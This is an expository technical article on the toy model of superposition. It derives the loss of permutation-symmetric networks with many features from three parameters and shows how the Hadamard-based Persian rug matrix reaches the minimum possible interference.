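# Symmetric solutions of the toy model of superposition with very many features

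## The toy model, its symmetric data and the limit of many features

The toy model of superposition is a small neural network trained to compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then reconstruct the original. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to study a problem in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the internal numbers of a trained network represent. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is that the network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons, and the toy model is about the simplest network in which that can happen. Its loss (the error that training reduces) still has no simple formula in general. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger found in *The Persian Rug* (2024) that the loss becomes tractable when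 there are very many properties and they all have the same statistics.

### Features, sparsity and superposition

A feature is a property that may be present or absent in an input, such as a text being in French or a word referring to Martin Luther King. The definition is unsettled for real networks, and Elhage and colleagues consider three candidates without committing to one. The toy model avoids this problem by defining each of the n coordinates of its input vector x as one feature. A zero means the feature is absent, and a positive number gives its strength.

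Most features are absent most of the time. For example, few words refer to any particular person. A feature is active with probability p, so high sparsity means small p.

The network passes x through a hidden layer of d numbers, where d is smaller than n. Each feature adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the hidden vector. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network in superposition represents more than d features by letting some of their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add the condition that a single decoder must recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. Sparsity makes this feasible because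 features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other.

### The network and its data

The version that Cowsik and colleagues solved computes

output = ReLU(W_out W_in x + b).

The encoder W_in has d rows and n columns and produces the hidden vector. The decoder W_out has n rows and d columns and maps the hidden vector back to n outputs. The bias b is a list of n constants, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. The two matrices affect the output only through their product, the overall matrix W = W_out W_in, which is n by n with rank at most d. Conversely, any n by n matrix of rank at most d can be factored into an encoder and a decoder of these shapes, so W and b describe the network completely. The diagonal entry W_ii determines how strongly feature i reaches its own output, and an off-diagonal entry W_ij determines how much of feature j leaks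 into output i.

The data are as plain as possible. Each x_i is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of all the other features. Its mean is therefore p/2 and its mean square p/3, which gives it the variance

v = p/3 − p²/4.

The number v recurs throughout because it is the expected squared error of a network that ignores a feature and always outputs its mean. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, averaged over inputs. In the figures below, this loss is divided by n to give a loss per feature. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and mention exponential and power-law distributions as equally natural.

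The 2022 model differs from this one in its weights and its loss. Its weights are tied, meaning that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so W must be a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Cowsik and colleagues train the two matrices separately, so their W can be any matrix of rank at most d. In the loss, Elhage and colleagues multiply the error on each feature by an importance. In their first experiments the importances fall off geometrically, so an error on one feature can add more to the loss than the same error on another. They also ran an experiment with equally important features, and the 2024 solution assumes equal importance throughout.

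### Relabelling the features

When the features are independent, identically distributed and equally important, relabeling them doesn't change the problem. If we shuffle the feature labels, and shuffle the rows and columns of any network's W and the entries of its b in the same way, the new network makes the same errors on the shuffled inputs as the old one made on the originals. The data are permutation symmetric, meaning that shuffled inputs are exactly as probable as the originals, so the loss is unchanged.

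The best weights need not treat all features alike. The symmetry guarantees only that a shuffled copy of a best network is also a best network, possibly a different one. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) contains a function of two parameters that shows this. The function depends on w₁ and w₂ only through their sum and product, and it is lowest where the sum is 3 and the product is 2. Its minima are therefore (1, 2) and (2, 1). Swapping the parameters turns one minimum into the other, and the function is higher at every point with w₁ = w₂.

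The smallest version of the toy model has two features and one hidden dimension. Suppose first that it lacks the ReLU. The network can use its hidden dimension for feature 1 and output the mean, p/2, for feature 2, which gives a total loss of v. Doing the reverse gives the same loss, and no linear network does better, by the argument given below for the linear baseline. Both networks are therefore optimal, and each favours one feature. Averaging their overall matrices would restore the symmetry, but the result is half the identity matrix, which has rank 2, and one hidden dimension allows only rank 1. Without the bottleneck's limit on rank, averaging a best linear network over all relabellings of the features would always give a symmetric network with the same loss, because the squared error of a linear map is convex in its weights.

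The ReLU makes it useful to store two features along exactly opposite directions, as an antipodal pair. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, the network restores it perfectly, and the ReLU sets the other output to zero because its input is negative. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, so the total loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3. At p = 0.01 that is about a hundredth of v. This code treats the two features identically, and it beats the one-feature codes whenever p is below 4/7. With half the scale and a bias of p/2, the antipodal code is better at every p below 1, so a one-feature code is never optimal here. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the same construction for any number of features.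 Storing one extra feature opposite an existing one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p and raises it by an amount proportional to p², so for sparse features a network without superposition is never optimal.

With two features, the ReLU favours symmetry, but this does not necessarily carry over to larger networks. Guo and colleagues trained tied-weight models on 10,000 statistically identical features, 50 of them active on average. Narrow models split the features into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and one with directions of almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. In wider models, all the directions had nearly the same length. General theory allows both outcomes. Arjevani (2024), in *Symmetry & Critical Points*, proved that if a symmetric function has a symmetric critical point (a point where the slope is zero in every direction),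 the critical points next to it generically break the symmetry. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained networks are symmetric. Cowsik and colleagues train networks, observe the symmetry, and only then put it into the loss.

### Exact and statistical symmetry

The observed symmetry is not exact, and could not be with many features per dimension. Exact permutation symmetry means that every relabelling of the features leaves W and b unchanged. All diagonal entries of W then equal one number a, and all off-diagonal entries equal one number c. Such a matrix has the eigenvalue a − c repeated n − 1 times and the single eigenvalue a + (n − 1)c. Since the rank of W cannot exceed d, the repeated eigenvalue must be zero when d < n − 1. Then c = a, so all entries of W are equal, and the network is useless because it returns the same number for all n features.

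The antipodal pair is an exception because d = n − 1. Three features in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues work through, are an exception for the same reason, and every pair of directions has an overlap of −1/2. There are no exceptions when n is greater than d + 1.

Statistical permutation symmetry asks for less. The rows of W may differ entry by entry, but they share

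- the same diagonal entry,
- the same bias,
- off-diagonal entries with the same statistics, so that the interference has the same mean and variance at every output.

Interference here means what the other active features add to one output before the ReLU, divided by the diagonal entry of W. Cowsik and colleagues also require that no small group of entries dominates a row, so that the interference, a sum of many small contributions, follows a bell curve. Two networks can meet all these conditions with very different matrices, such as one that looks random and one with the regular, woven pattern that gives the Persian rug its name.

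### Many features at a fixed ratio

In a finite network these conditions hold only approximately. They can become exact only in the limit where n and d grow without bound while the compression ratio r = d/n and the activity probability p stay fixed. Cowsik and colleagues use the physics term "thermodynamic limit" for this, by analogy with a gas whose pressure does not depend on the position of any one molecule.

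Their paper misstates the limit at one point. They write n_d for the hidden width and n_s for the number of features, and say the symmetry holds "in the n_d/n_s → ∞ limit". But that ratio is r, which is below 1 in any network that compresses. The phrase must be a misprint for n_s → ∞ at fixed ratio, which agrees with the paper's introduction and with its experiments, where the symmetry sharpens as n_s grows.

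When p is fixed, the typical number of active features, pn, grows with n. With 10,000 features and p = 0.01, about 100 are active at once, and any given output receives a little interference from nearly all of them. In the small networks where Elhage and colleagues found pairs and pentagons, by contrast, an input seldom has more than a few active features, and the exact angle between two directions matters a great deal. In the limit of many features, high sparsity means that p is small, but pn is still large.

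### The linear baseline

The best network without a ReLU is the baseline for measuring how much of the network's performance is due to the ReLU. This baseline's loss has an exact formula.

Without the ReLU the output is Wx + b. Whatever W is, the best bias is the one that makes the average error zero, and what remains is the expected squared length of (I − W)(x − μ), where I is the identity matrix and μ is the mean input. The features are independent and each has variance v, so this expectation equals v times the sum of the squared entries of I − W. Now W has rank at most d, which means that it sends at least n − d mutually perpendicular directions to zero. On each of these I − W changes nothing, and each adds 1 to the sum. The sum is therefore at least n − d, and it equals n − d when W is a perpendicular projection onto some d-dimensional subspace. Dividing by n gives the smallest loss per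 feature:

(1 − r)(p/3 − p²/4).

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, reach the same result for tied weights and mean-zero data with a short eigenvalue argument. Each eigenvalue λ of W reduces the total loss by 2λ − λ² in units of the variance. This reduction is at most 1, and at most d eigenvalues are nonzero.

Each hidden dimension therefore reduces the loss by the variance of one feature. A network with r = 0.1 removes a tenth of the loss, however sparse the data are; at p = 0.01 the loss falls from 0.00331 to 0.00298. When the features are equal, the loss does not depend on which projection the network uses. The network can keep d features perfectly and discard the rest, or it can spread its capacity evenly, so that every output carries a fraction r of its own feature plus interference from the others. A linear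 network therefore neither gains nor loses from this kind of superposition. A linear decoder cannot exploit sparsity in the antipodal code either. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for two features that are either on or off, the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained at every p.

In the trained ReLU networks of Cowsik and colleagues, by contrast, the loss drops immediately as r increases from zero, and the sparser the data, the smaller the r at which most of the loss is gone. Antipodal pairs do not explain this drop, because at r = 0.1 they can represent only a fifth of the features. The rest still contribute v each, so the loss falls by about 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the linear network. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that a nonlinearity can reduce the loss far more in a related model. With an activation that cubes its input, more than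 d³ features and p below roughly 1/d³, the total loss falls by an amount of order p·d³, compared with p·d for a linear network. Their data are symmetric about zero and their p shrinks as the network grows, so the theorem does not apply to the ReLU at fixed p and r. A solution for that case has to explain how d hidden numbers can represent ten or more times as many features when each output is only a ReLU applied to a single sum of signal and interference.

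## How the loss comes to depend on three numbers

A toy model with 8,192 features and 819 hidden dimensions has more than 13 million trainable weights. If the weights have statistical permutation symmetry, its loss is still very nearly a function of three numbers: the common diagonal a of the overall matrix W, the common bias b, and the standard deviation σ of the interference. Cowsik and colleagues derive this by considering one output at a time and treating the interference in it as Gaussian noise.

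### One output at a time

Output i is the ReLU of row i of W times x, plus a bias b_i. Separating the diagonal entry a from the rest of the row gives

output i = ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b_i), with ν_i = (1/a) Σ W_ij x_j,

where the sum runs over every j except i. The term ν_i is the interference at output i. The features are independent, so its mean and variance are simple sums over the row:

- mean of ν_i = (p/2a) Σ W_ij
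- variance of ν_i = (v/a²) Σ W_ij²

Here v = p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of one feature, as before.

When n = 8,192, r = 0.1, p = 0.01 and a = 1, a typical off-diagonal entry in a good network is about 0.03, and about 82 features are active in a typical input. The interference is then a sum of about 82 small positive and negative contributions, and its standard deviation is about 0.17.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian unless a few terms dominate it. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and variance, so the thousands of off-diagonal entries in row i affect the distribution of ν_i only through their sum and their sum of squares. The bias can cancel the mean of the interference, which leaves only the sum of squares. From here on, ν_i has mean zero, and b_i includes the original mean multiplied by a.

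Under the Gaussian approximation, each row's loss depends on that row's diagonal entry, bias and interference variance, and the network's loss is the average over rows. Statistical permutation symmetry makes these three numbers the same in every row, so one formula in them gives the loss of the whole network.

Gaussian interference can occur without this symmetry. In the narrow networks where Guo and colleagues found that identical features split into two groups, the interference can be close to Gaussian even though the diagonals are far from equal. Their theory accounts for the unequal diagonals with a fourth number, the fraction f of features that the network represents. The loss per feature is f times the loss of a represented feature, plus (1 − f)v for the ignored features.

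### The loss formula

Since ν_i leaves out feature i, it is independent of x_i, and its distribution is the same whether feature i is active or not. With the index dropped, the loss per feature is

L(a, b, σ) = (1 − p) × off-loss + p × on-loss,

where

- off-loss = E[ReLU(aν + b)²],
- on-loss = E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²].

The strength u is uniform between 0 and 1, ν is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and E denotes the average over both.

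The off-loss has a closed form. Write s = aσ for the standard deviation of the interference after scaling, φ for the standard Gaussian density and Φ for its cumulative probability. A Gaussian integral then gives

off-loss = (s² + b²) Φ(b/s) + s b φ(b/s).

At b = 0 the off-loss is s²/2, because the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise. A negative bias reduces it quickly. For b < 0, the off-loss is at most (s²/2) exp(−b²/2s²), the bound Cowsik and colleagues use.

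For the on-loss, the same integral applies at each strength u. With m = au + b, the expected squared error is

u² − 2u[mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)] + (m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s),

and the on-loss is the average of this expression over u from 0 to 1. A computer evaluates it almost instantly, so finding the best a and b for a given σ takes no training.

The formulas show the trade-off between the two losses. The table uses p = 0.01 and σ = 0.17, about the smallest interference that a network with r = 0.1 can have.

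| a | b | off-loss | on-loss | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0145 | 0.026 | 0.0146 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.00033 | 0.084 | 0.0012 |
| 1.5 | −0.57 | 0.00018 | 0.079 | 0.00097 |

With no bias, the network's loss is over four times that of a network that always outputs the mean, v = 0.0033. The network reproduces active features fairly well, but 99 per cent of features are inactive, and each of their outputs contains leftover noise. A bias of −0.3 reduces the off-loss by a factor of about 44. It also lowers every active output, which triples the on-loss, but this adds little to the total loss because the on-loss has a weight of only 0.01. The last row uses values of a and b that are close to the best. Its loss is about 29 per cent of v, compared with 90 per cent for the best linear network at r = 0.1.

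The best network reconstructs weak features badly. With a = 1.5 and b = −0.57, an active feature without interference produces output only if its strength exceeds 0.38. A feature of strength 0.5 produces 0.18, and one of strength 1 produces 0.93. The threshold still lowers the total loss because it suppresses thousands of inactive outputs.

### The best diagonal entry

The best a has a formula of its own. Write the bias as b = ac, so that c is the bias measured in units of the diagonal. For positive a, the factor a can move outside the ReLU, and the output becomes aR, where

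R = ReLU(x + ν + c).

The loss is now E[(x − aR)²], which is a quadratic in a. Minimising it is a linear regression of the feature x on the single predictor R, without an intercept. The best slope is

a = E[xR] / E[R²],

and the loss at that slope is

L = p/3 − (E[xR])² / E[R²].

x and R are never negative, so the best a is positive, as the derivation assumed. (Cowsik and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that their trained networks have no negative "off-diagonal" elements. They must mean diagonal elements, since their off-diagonal entries scatter around zero.) For a given σ, the only unknown left is c, which can be found with a one-variable search.

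That search can give a value of a above 1, as in the table, because the threshold subtracts something from every active feature and a larger slope restores part of it. When the interference is very strong, R carries little information about x, and the regression gives a small slope.

The parameters a and b are free, but the limited rank of W keeps σ² at or above v(n/d − 1). Cowsik and colleagues argue that the loss should grow with σ because more noise makes reconstruction harder. This can be proved when a and b take their best values. Gaussian interference with a larger σ is the sum of Gaussian interference with a smaller σ and an independent term ξ. For any fixed ξ, the network behaves like one with the smaller σ and the bias b + aξ. The loss at the larger σ is therefore an average of the losses at the smaller σ over many biases, which cannot be lower than the loss at the best bias. So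 among symmetric networks with Gaussian interference, a network with the smallest possible σ has the lowest loss.

### Why a deterministic sum acts as noise

The randomness in the formula comes from averaging over inputs while the weights stay fixed. The network itself is deterministic, so each ν_i has a definite value once the input x is fixed, and someone who knew x could subtract it.

Output i cannot subtract the interference because its decoder receives only a single number, a(x_i + ν_i) + b. An active feature of strength 0.5 with interference 0.1 gives the same number as a feature of strength 0.6 with no interference, so the network returns the same output for both. Even if another function replaced the ReLU, the best it could do would be to return the average of x_i over all inputs that produce this sum. Cowsik and colleagues state the general principle that a decoder with limited computational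 capacity cannot exploit complicated deterministic correlations, so they act on it like noise.

A more capable decoder could do better with the same hidden numbers. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover sparse vectors from a small number of linear measurements. Its methods use all d measurements and the known encoder matrix in an optimisation problem that solves for the whole of x at once. Cowsik and colleagues point out that these methods can recover sparse data exactly under suitable conditions. So the hidden layer may contain enough information to determine x even when the toy model makes errors. The errors come from reading out each feature separately, with one weighted sum and one ReLU.

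The interferences at different outputs are also far from independent. All n sums x_i + ν_i come from only d hidden numbers, so knowing some of the sums restricts the rest. This dependence does not affect the loss formula, because the total squared error is a sum over outputs, and the average of a sum depends only on the distribution of each term.

### When the interference is Gaussian

The Lyapunov condition is a precise version of the requirement that no small group of terms dominates the sum. For independent terms, it requires a certain ratio to tend to zero. The numerator is the sum of each term's mean cubed absolute deviation from its own mean, and the denominator is the 3/2 power of the sum's variance. If the condition holds, the distribution of the sum, rescaled to mean zero and unit variance, tends to a Gaussian.

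To check the condition, Cowsik and colleagues compute the following ratio from the weights:

Λ = max over i of Σ |W_ij|³ / (Σ W_ij²)^(3/2),

with both sums over j ≠ i. If only one off-diagonal entry in a row is nonzero, the ratio for that row is 1. If k entries have equal size and the others are zero, it is 1/√k. A small Λ therefore means that even in the worst row many features share in the interference. In their trained networks Λ falls towards zero as n grows.

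Λ describes only the weights, while the Lyapunov condition concerns the products W_ij x_j. The following correction for sparse inputs is not in their paper. When p is small, the mean cubed deviation of a feature is about p/4 and its variance is about p/3. Both factor out of the sums, and the full ratio is

(p/4) / (p/3)^(3/2) × Λ ≈ 1.3 Λ/√p.

At fixed p, the extra factor is constant, so it does not change the limit. In a finite network it can be large, for example 13 at p = 0.01.

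A row of independent Gaussian entries has Λ ≈ 1.6/√n, so the full ratio is about 2.1/√(pn). The quality of the Gaussian approximation therefore depends on pn, the mean number of active features, and not on n alone. The table shows this for such rows at p = 0.01.

| | n = 128 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of active features, pn | 1.3 | 82 |
| Λ | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| Full ratio, 1.3 Λ/√p | 1.8 | 0.23 |
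| Probability that no other feature is active | 0.28 | below 10⁻³⁵ |
| Excess kurtosis of the interference | about 4 | about 0.06 |

At n = 128, the interference is far from Gaussian, even though Λ looks small. In 28 per cent of inputs no other feature is active, so the interference takes exactly the same value in all of them, which creates a spike in its distribution that a Gaussian doesn't have. Excess kurtosis, which measures the weight of a distribution's tails, is zero for a Gaussian, and a value of 4 indicates much heavier tails. The tails matter here because the off-loss comes entirely from interference large enough to cross the threshold.

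The approximation is good at n = 8,192, although the Berry–Esseen theorem guarantees only that the error in any cumulative probability is at most about 0.56 times the full ratio, which gives 0.13. In the best network of the earlier table, interference crosses the threshold only about 1 per cent of the time, so an error of 0.13 would be far larger than the probability being estimated. The actual error is much smaller. The off-diagonal entries take both signs, which largely cancels the skewness of the sum, and the small excess kurtosis indicates that the tails are nearly right too.

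The condition on pn also restricts the three-number formula to limits in which pn grows as well as n. If p shrinks as 1/n, so that one feature is active on average at every n, the formula doesn't apply. With random entries Λ still tends to zero, but the interference never becomes Gaussian, because it remains a sum of zero, one or a few terms.

Guo and colleagues treat small pn more carefully. They model the interference as Gaussian for a given number of active features, with a variance proportional to that number, then average over the number. When 82 features are active on average, the number typically varies by about 11 per cent from input to input, so a single σ is a fair summary, but when the average is 1.3 it varies by almost 90 per cent. For finite networks that represent every feature, their predicted loss is still slightly higher than the measured loss. The gap closes when pn is much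 larger than 1 and much smaller than n.

### What insensitivity to fine details means

Cowsik and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as "sensitive to individual weights only through their large-scale statistics". The loss formula makes this exact for a sequence of ever larger networks at fixed p and r, with statistical permutation symmetry and Λ tending to zero. Replacing the off-diagonal entries of each W leaves the limiting loss per feature unchanged if Λ still tends to zero and the diagonal, the biases, and the sum and sum of squares of the off-diagonal entries in each row stay the same. The row sums can also change, provided the biases compensate.

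The new matrix must still have rank at most d. Shuffling the off-diagonal entries within each row, for instance, preserves all the row statistics but almost always produces a matrix of much higher rank.

The statement also does not imply that the loss is robust to changing many weights at once. In the network with n = 8,192 and r = 0.1, doubling one typical off-diagonal entry raises that row's interference variance by about 0.04 per cent. But adding independent random noise, as large as a typical entry, to every off-diagonal entry doubles the variance in every row, which raises the loss. Two networks with the same three numbers can also reconstruct a particular input differently, since only their average errors agree. If a few entries dominate each row, the formula no longer applies, and networks with the same three numbers can have different losses.

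### Universality theorems for structured matrices

Mathematicians who study signal recovery have proved related results, called universality, which show that highly structured matrices behave like random ones. Their problem is usually harder than the toy model's because their algorithms multiply by the same matrix many times. The vector being multiplied soon depends on the matrix, so the ordinary central limit theorem no longer applies.

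In *Universality of Approximate Message Passing with Semi-Random Matrices*, Dudeja, Lu and Sen (2022) study algorithms that repeatedly multiply a vector by a matrix and apply a scalar function to each entry. They start from a fixed N by N matrix with small entries, bounded norm and nearly perpendicular rows of nearly equal length, then flip the signs of randomly chosen rows and the matching columns. If the functions are smooth and a correction removes their linear part, the entries of the vector after any fixed number of steps have a Gaussian distribution in the limit of large N. The variances depend on the matrix only through the common length of its rows. One suitable starting matrix is a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows, after rescaling. This construction uses only N random signs, while a fully random matrix uses on the order of N² random numbers.

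A companion paper, *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices* (Dudeja, Sen and Lu, 2022), includes subsampled Hadamard matrices. It recovers an unknown signal β from measurements y = Xβ plus noise by minimising the squared error plus a convex penalty on each entry of β. One choice of X takes a random subset of the rows of a Hadamard matrix and gives each column a random sign. In the limit, the recovery algorithm has the same error with this X as with a random matrix whose rows are perpendicular and of equal length. In experiments with about two million unknowns, a tenth of them nonzero, several structured matrices matched random ones with the same spectrum.

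This theorem applies to the toy model, although the paper does not discuss it. The first step of the algorithm computes XᵀXβ, where Xᵀ is the transpose of X, and applies a scalar function to each entry. If there is no measurement noise and the penalty grows linearly for positive entries and extremely steeply for negative ones, the scalar function is a ReLU with a negative bias, except at very negative inputs. If β is the sparse input x, this first step is a tied-weight toy model with W = XᵀX. The theorem implies that the model's limiting loss is the same for a randomly signed subsampled Hadamard matrix as for a random matrix with the same spectrum. The theorem's assumptions resemble statistical permutation symmetry. They require XᵀX and its powers to be close, entry by entry, to multiples of the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of XᵀX must therefore be nearly equal and the off-diagonal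 ones small, and the condition on its square makes the interference variance nearly equal in all rows.

For a single multiplication by W, the Lyapunov argument gives the same conclusion without random signs. The universality theorems extend the equivalence to many multiplications. They do not show that training produces such matrices, nor do they estimate the loss at a particular n. They also assume that the distribution of the signal stays fixed as N grows, so they do not cover a p that shrinks with the number of features.

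Removing the random signs altogether is harder. Gorini, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Universality of first-order methods on random and deterministic matrices*, prove such a result for deterministic orthogonal matrices with small entries, including Hadamard matrices, but only when the scalar functions are polynomials. The ReLU is not a polynomial, though they expect that approximation could extend the result. They must also remove the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The usual Hadamard matrix has a row of identical entries, so multiplying it by a vector of ones gives a vector with one huge coordinate and zeros elsewhere, which can disrupt the later steps. The toy model's inputs also have a component in this direction, because every feature has the positive mean p/2. This component only adds a constant to each output before the ReLU, and if the constant is the same for every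 output, the common bias cancels it.

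## The least possible interference and the Persian rug matrix that reaches it

A symmetric network can have any diagonal entry a and any bias b, but it cannot make the interference arbitrarily weak. With n features and d hidden dimensions, the interference variance satisfies

σ² ≥ (4p − 3p²)/12 × (1/r − 1),

where the first factor is v, the variance of one feature. Cowsik and colleagues prove this bound and construct a matrix, the Persian rug, that reaches it exactly. At p = 0.01 and r = 0.1 the bound is 0.0033 × 9 ≈ 0.030. The standard deviation of the interference is then at least 0.17, about a third of the mean strength of an active feature.

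When p and r are both small, the bound is close to p/(3r). Making the features ten times rarer therefore lowers the bound about as much as making the hidden layer ten times wider.

### A proof from the trace and the rank

Interference is measured relative to the diagonal, so we can divide W by a, which makes every diagonal entry 1 and leaves the rank unchanged. The interference variance at output i is then v times the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries in row i. Write ‖W‖² for the sum of all n² squared entries. The diagonal contributes n to it, so the average interference variance over the n outputs is

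(v/n)(‖W‖² − n).

It remains to show that ‖W‖² is at least n²/d. Cowsik and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. The diagonal entries of W add up to n. This sum is the trace, which always equals the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. W has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero.
3. The Schur decomposition writes W as QUQ†. Here Q is unitary (a rotation or reflection, possibly with complex entries), Q† is its conjugate transpose, and U has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros below it. Unitary matrices preserve the sum of squared entries, so ‖W‖² = ‖U‖², which is at least the sum of the squared absolute values of the eigenvalues.
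4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the absolute values of d numbers add up to at least n, their squares add up to at least n²/d.

The average interference variance is therefore at least v(n/d − 1). In a symmetric network every output has the same variance, so the average is σ².

The third step is necessary because W need not be symmetric when the encoder and decoder are separate. For a symmetric matrix, ‖W‖² equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, but a matrix that isn't symmetric can have large entries and small eigenvalues. For example, the 2 by 2 matrix with a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere has only zero eigenvalues.

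*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a shorter proof that uses singular values instead of eigenvalues. It also shows that the diagonal entries need not be equal, only nonzero. Dividing each row by its own diagonal entry doesn't change the rank, so the same bound holds for the network's average interference variance.

They show why the division matters with three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, whose overlaps are −1/2. Shrinking the three decoder rows by factors of 10, 20 and 20 reduces the largest off-diagonal entry to 1/20 in absolute value. But the diagonal entries shrink by the same factors, so each output has as much interference relative to its signal as before.

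A network can get below the bound only by ignoring some features, as the narrow models of Guo and colleagues nearly do. If it gives directions to only a fraction f of the features, the proof applies to those features alone, and their average interference variance is at least v(f/r − 1). At r = 0.1, ignoring half the features lowers the bound from 9v to 4v, but each ignored feature adds its full variance v to the loss.

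### The matrices that reach the bound

For equality, U must have nothing above its diagonal, and the d nonzero eigenvalues must all equal n/d. W is then symmetric and has the form

W = (n/d) P,

where P is the perpendicular projection onto a d-dimensional subspace and every diagonal entry of P is d/n, which is r. (Cowsik and colleagues give the nonzero eigenvalues as 1, which is true of P but not of a W with ones on its diagonal.)

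The equality case also explains the factor 1/r − 1. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P, and the squared entries in row i of P add up to the diagonal entry P_ii = r. The feature's own entry contributes r², so the leaks from other features contribute r − r². Dividing P by r to restore the diagonal to 1 divides the squared entries by r², which gives 1/r − 1. The calculation holds for every row, so all outputs have exactly the same interference variance.

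The projection P is also the best linear network that treats all features alike. Under the Gaussian approximation, the best symmetric ReLU network has the overall matrix (a/r)P, so adding the ReLU and the bias changes only the scale of the best matrix. At p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, they raise the best diagonal entry from 0.1 to about 1.5, because the bias suppresses most of the leaks, which grow with the signal.

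The optimal W is symmetric, so a network with tied weights can also reach it. Training the decoder separately from the encoder therefore cannot lower the minimum of σ.

### The Welch bound and tight frames

For tied weights, the bound is much older than the toy model. If every feature direction has length 1, the entry W_ij is the dot product, or overlap, of the directions of features i and j. L. R. Welch proved in 1974 that the squared overlaps of n unit vectors in d dimensions, including each vector's overlap with itself, add up to at least n²/d. He was interested in communication systems where several signals share a channel and interfere with each other when they overlap.

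Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, distinguish this inequality from a corollary about the largest overlap. The largest squared overlap between two different vectors cannot be smaller than the average, so it is at least

(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

With n = 8,192 and d = 819, some pair of features must therefore overlap by at least 0.033.

The sum of squares reaches its lower bound when the vectors form a tight frame. In a tight frame, the squared dot products of any vector y with all n vectors add up to n/d times the squared length of y, so the vectors cover every direction of the space equally. The largest overlap reaches its lower bound only if the vectors form a tight frame and all pairs overlap by the same absolute amount. Such a set is called an equiangular tight frame. The antipodal pair and the three directions at 120 degrees are examples.

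The interference variance is a sum of squares, so the toy model needs only a tight frame to minimise it. Datta and colleagues note that any unit vectors that minimise the sum of squared overlaps form a tight frame. Such frames exist whenever n is at least d, whereas equiangular tight frames exist only for particular combinations of n and d.

Welch also proved lower bounds on the sums of the fourth, sixth and higher even powers of the overlaps, which can restrict the shape of the interference distribution as well as its variance. The bound on fourth powers is informative only if n exceeds d(d + 1)/2, which for d = 819 means more than 335,000 features, and the bounds on higher powers need even more. In the limit at fixed r, n grows only in proportion to d, so eventually only the bound on squares is informative.

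### Random weights come close

The bound allows the encoder and decoder to be chosen together. Borobia and colleagues also show that, for a given encoder, the best decoder row for feature i leaves an interference variance of v(1/h_i − 1), where h_i is the feature's leverage. The leverages are the diagonal entries of the projection matrix onto the space spanned by the encoder's rows. Each lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to d.

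The features therefore divide a fixed total of d hidden dimensions, and h_i is feature i's share. A feature with a whole dimension to itself has leverage 1 and no interference. The average leverage is r. Because 1/h rises faster as h shrinks than it falls as h grows, unequal leverages raise the average interference, which is smallest, at v(1/r − 1), when all leverages are equal.

Random encoders have nearly equal leverages, since a random subspace of high dimension lies at almost the same angle to every coordinate axis. Borobia and colleagues generated seven encoders with independent Gaussian entries and between 4.5 and 85.3 features per dimension. With the best linear decoder, the mean squared interference was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. Using the transpose of the encoder as the decoder gives more interference. For random unit vectors, it is about (n − 1)/(n − d) times the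 minimum, or 11 per cent above it at r = 0.1. Separate decoder weights therefore reduce the interference of a random encoder, although they cannot lower the overall minimum.

Borobia and colleagues conclude that a code's closeness to the bound is not evidence that it has learned an efficient arrangement. So a designer of a symmetric network does not need a special matrix to get a small σ. The Persian rug is still useful because its weights follow a regular pattern and look nothing like random numbers, yet Cowsik and colleagues report that its loss equals that of trained networks. If so, the pattern makes no difference to the loss.

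### Building the rug

The rug starts from a Hadamard matrix H, whose columns, like its rows, are perpendicular. Let n be a power of two, number the features from 0 to n − 1, and write the numbers in binary. The entries are

H_ij = (−1)^(number of positions where i and j both have a 1).

For example, 5 is 101 in binary and 7 is 111. They share two 1s, so H_57 = +1. The numbers 5 and 6 (110) share only one, so H_56 = −1. Column 0 contains only +1s, and every other column has equally many +1s and −1s.

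Now choose any d columns and call the set of their numbers S. The Persian rug matrix is

R_ij = (1/d) Σ H_ik H_kj, with the sum over k in S.

The corresponding network has tied weights and one hidden dimension for each k in S. Feature j enters that dimension with weight H_kj/√d. Except for column 0, each hidden value is the sum of half the features minus the sum of the other half, all divided by √d. Every feature direction has length 1 and points to a corner of a d-dimensional cube. R_ij is the number of hidden dimensions where features i and j have the same sign minus the number where their signs differ, all divided by d.

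A feature always agrees with itself, so the diagonal entries of R are 1. The columns are perpendicular and have squared length n, so multiplying R by a chosen column returns that column times n/d, and multiplying R by any other column gives zero. R is therefore n/d times a projection, and it reaches the bound exactly at every n, not only in the limit.

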